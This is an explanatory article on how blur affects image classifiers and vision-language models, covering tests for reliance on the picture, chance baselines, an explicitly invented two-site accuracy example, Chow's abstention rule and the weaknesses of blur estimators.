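A model's answer may also stay the same under blur because the picture had little influence on it. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, use the term "visual ignorance" for cases where a model registers the relevant visual information but doesn't base its answer on it. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures, such as one of an ostrich with two legs. When an edit changed the correct count, for example by adding a third leg, the model still gave the old answer in 131 of those 138 cases. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar count, a small network trained to read its intermediate layers could recover the correct number.

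Zhou and colleagues then blurred the images from twelve benchmarks in seven steps. Depending on the model, 29 to 48% of answers stayed the same at every step. On RePOPE, which asks whether a certain object is in a photograph, accuracy fell from 92.7 to 56.8%. But about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct.

The last figure is less surprising than it looks, because an answer that doesn't change under blur is as correct as it was on the sharp picture. A model could be right on 93% of sharp pictures and, like the models in thick fog, answer "no" to everything once it can't make anything out. About half of its answers, the original "no" answers, would stay the same, and about 93% of those would be correct. Its overall accuracy would fall to 50%. These results would nearly match those on RePOPE, even though the model relied on the pictures when they were clear.

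Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some unchanged answers may also be justified because enough of the picture remains. They write that outlines are indistinguishable at the strongest blur, which uses a window 61 pixels wide, but such a window can't produce a σ above about 18 pixels. On a photograph 640 pixels wide, this is equivalent to a σ of about 6 at 224 pixels, and people in the model-vs-human blur test still identified roughly 60% of objects at that level. The blur would be more severe if the researchers had shrunk the photographs first.

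Removing the picture altogether is a cleaner test. LLaVA-7B answered 54.7% of the questions correctly with sharp pictures and 34.2% with none. It could therefore get much of its score without pictures, by lucky guesses or by inferring the answer from the question.

### Blurring until nothing is left

Before relying on a classifier, users can check whether its accuracy falls to chance on test pictures blurred until people can no longer tell what they show. If it doesn't, the classifier is getting the answer from something other than the visible content people would use. It is important to have people try to identify the blurred pictures, since the strength of a blur in pixels is a poor guide to what they can still recognise.

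"Chance" means the best score possible without seeing the picture, which is often higher than one divided by the number of categories. If 60% of a clinic's patients are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 60% of the time. Fauzan and Surya measured this baseline directly by showing their models a plain grey image or the photograph from another question. With four options, the models scored 24 to 30%. In a pilot study, they had scored only 11 to 16% on grey images, which showed that the wrong options seemed more plausible than the right ones. The range of scores expected from guessing also depends on sample size. With 400 pictures and four equally likely answers, guessing will usually score between 21 and 29%, so a result of 28% is no cause for concern.

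A score clearly above chance needs an explanation. The explanation may be harmless, since blur preserves average colour and a classifier may still use it to tell forests from beaches. But the colour might also indicate which camera took a medical photograph, and one camera may belong to a hospital with sicker patients. The classifier would then do well in the test and fail at a hospital with different equipment.

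The check can show that a classifier uses the wrong part of the picture, but passing it doesn't prove that the classifier uses the right part. A classifier that recognises boats by the water around them, for example, will also fall to chance when the water is no longer visible.

### Why looks are a poor guide

Staff cannot reliably tell by eye which pictures to discard. People judge a picture by how it appears on their screen and whether they can recognise the subject, while the classifier's accuracy depends on the details it needs and what it has learned to handle. A photograph 4,000 pixels wide with a blur of σ = 20 looks poor at full size, but shrinking it to 224 pixels reduces the blur to a σ of about 1.1, which many classifiers tolerate well. A picture can also look fine but lack the detail needed to classify it, as with the eye photographs in Thailand.

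Fauzan and Surya give an example with the fog from ImageNet-C, which at its highest severity leaves about a quarter of the original contrast. The pictures look badly degraded, yet all five models stayed within five percentage points of their accuracy on clear photographs. Judging by eye can therefore lead people to overestimate or underestimate a classifier's accuracy, and the only way to find out how a classifier performs at a given level of blur is to measure it.

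### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A classifier is right on 92% of sharp images, 80% of mildly blurred ones and 45% of strongly blurred ones. Two sites each send it 10,000 images:

| Blur | Accuracy | Images at site A | Errors at site A | Images at site B | Errors at site B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 9,000 | 720 | 6,000 | 480 |
| Mild | 80% | 700 | 140 | 1,000 | 200 |
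| Strong | 45% | 300 | 165 | 3,000 | 1,650 |
| All images | – | 10,000 | 1,025 | 10,000 | 2,330 |

The classifier's overall accuracy at site A is 89.8%, which doesn't show its trouble with blur. Strongly blurred images make up 3% of the total but account for 16% of the errors. If site A sends these images to people, the classifier is right on 91.1% of the rest. The gain in accuracy is small, but the answers removed were more likely to be wrong than right.

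At site B the same classifier scores only 76.7%, because the mixture of images is different. A buyer who relied on site A's 89.8% would be badly misled, but could have predicted the result from the accuracy at each level of blur. With the same limit, accuracy on the remaining images at site B rises to 90.3%, nearly as high as at site A. But people then have to handle 3,000 images instead of 300, so site B would probably do better to fix its cameras.

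### Setting the limit

The theory of when a classifier should decline goes back to a rule by Chow from 1970. As *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) explains, the best policy is to decline whenever the probability of being right falls below a threshold that depends on the cost of declining. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, a review by a person costs R, and the reviewer is wrong with probability h. Declining is then cheaper when the classifier's accuracy a satisfies

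a < 1 − h − R/E

If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time and an error costs four times as much as a review, the confidence threshold is 70%, so only the strongly blurred images in the invented example go to reviewers. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold rises to 85% and the mildly blurred images go to reviewers too.

Chow's rule normally uses the classifier's confidence as the probability of being right. This can work very well on ordinary photographs. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* cites a 2017 result in which a network that answered only the 60% of ImageNet pictures it was most confident about had a top-5 error rate of 2%. But the same paper warns that a confidence threshold can stop reflecting the evidence when the evidence disappears, and Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, note that researchers have rarely studied such rules on pictures that differ from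 the training set. For blurred images, it is safer to use accuracy measured at each level of blur instead of confidence.

To measure how accuracy changes with blur, a site should collect its own images as they arrive, including the bad ones, and label them using a better source than the image itself, such as a sharp retake or a laboratory result. Otherwise the worst images will be left out because nobody can label them, and accuracy under strong blur will look too high. The site then uses a program to estimate the blur of each image, ideally after resizing it to the classifier's input size, and calculates accuracy separately for each range of blur.

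Strongly blurred images may be scarce. At site A, finding 100 of them would mean searching through more than 3,000 images, and even with 100, a measured accuracy of 45% could easily be off by 10 points. The site can use artificially blurred copies at first, since networks that do better on artificial blur generally do better on real blur too, but it should replace them with real examples as it collects them.

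Once the limit is set, the program estimates the blur of each new image before classification and rejects the image if the estimate is over the limit. *Edges Before Embeddings* (2026) describes a small network that does this before images reach a vision-language model, with a threshold that the operator can adjust. The paper recommends asking for a new photograph of an unreadable receipt instead of sharpening the old one, because a sharpening program would guess at the missing detail. If a retake is impossible, the image goes to a person.

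Confidence scores are still useful below the limit for picking out doubtful answers among images with similar blur. The site should calibrate them separately for each range of blur, because a correction fitted to clear photographs can work very badly on distorted ones.

### Where a blur limit fails

Most simple blur estimators measure how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and average the result over the whole image. If the camera focused on the shelf behind a medicine bottle, the average will be high and the image will pass, although the label is unreadable. A portrait with a deliberately soft background may be rejected even though the face is sharp. Estimating blur only in the part of the image that contains the object helps in both cases, provided the program can find the object in a blurred image.

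Motion blur can also go undetected. Horizontal movement smears vertical edges but leaves horizontal ones sharp, so a picture of a striped shirt or a bookshelf may still get a good score. Measuring each direction separately and using the worst result would catch many of these cases. Noise is harder to handle, because a photograph taken in poor light may be both blurred and grainy, and a simple estimator counts the grain as fine detail. Plain objects cause false alarms, since a white cup on a white table has few edges even in perfect focus.

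A single limit can also be wrong for some of the categories it covers. If a classifier recognises blurred bicycles well but confuses blurred pills, its average accuracy may be acceptable while its accuracy on pills is not. The site should therefore check accuracy separately for the categories where mistakes would be most harmful, and set a stricter limit for those if necessary. It also needs people to review a random sample of the images that pass, because a new camera, a dirty lens or an update to the classifier can make the old measurements obsolete without changing the blur scores.
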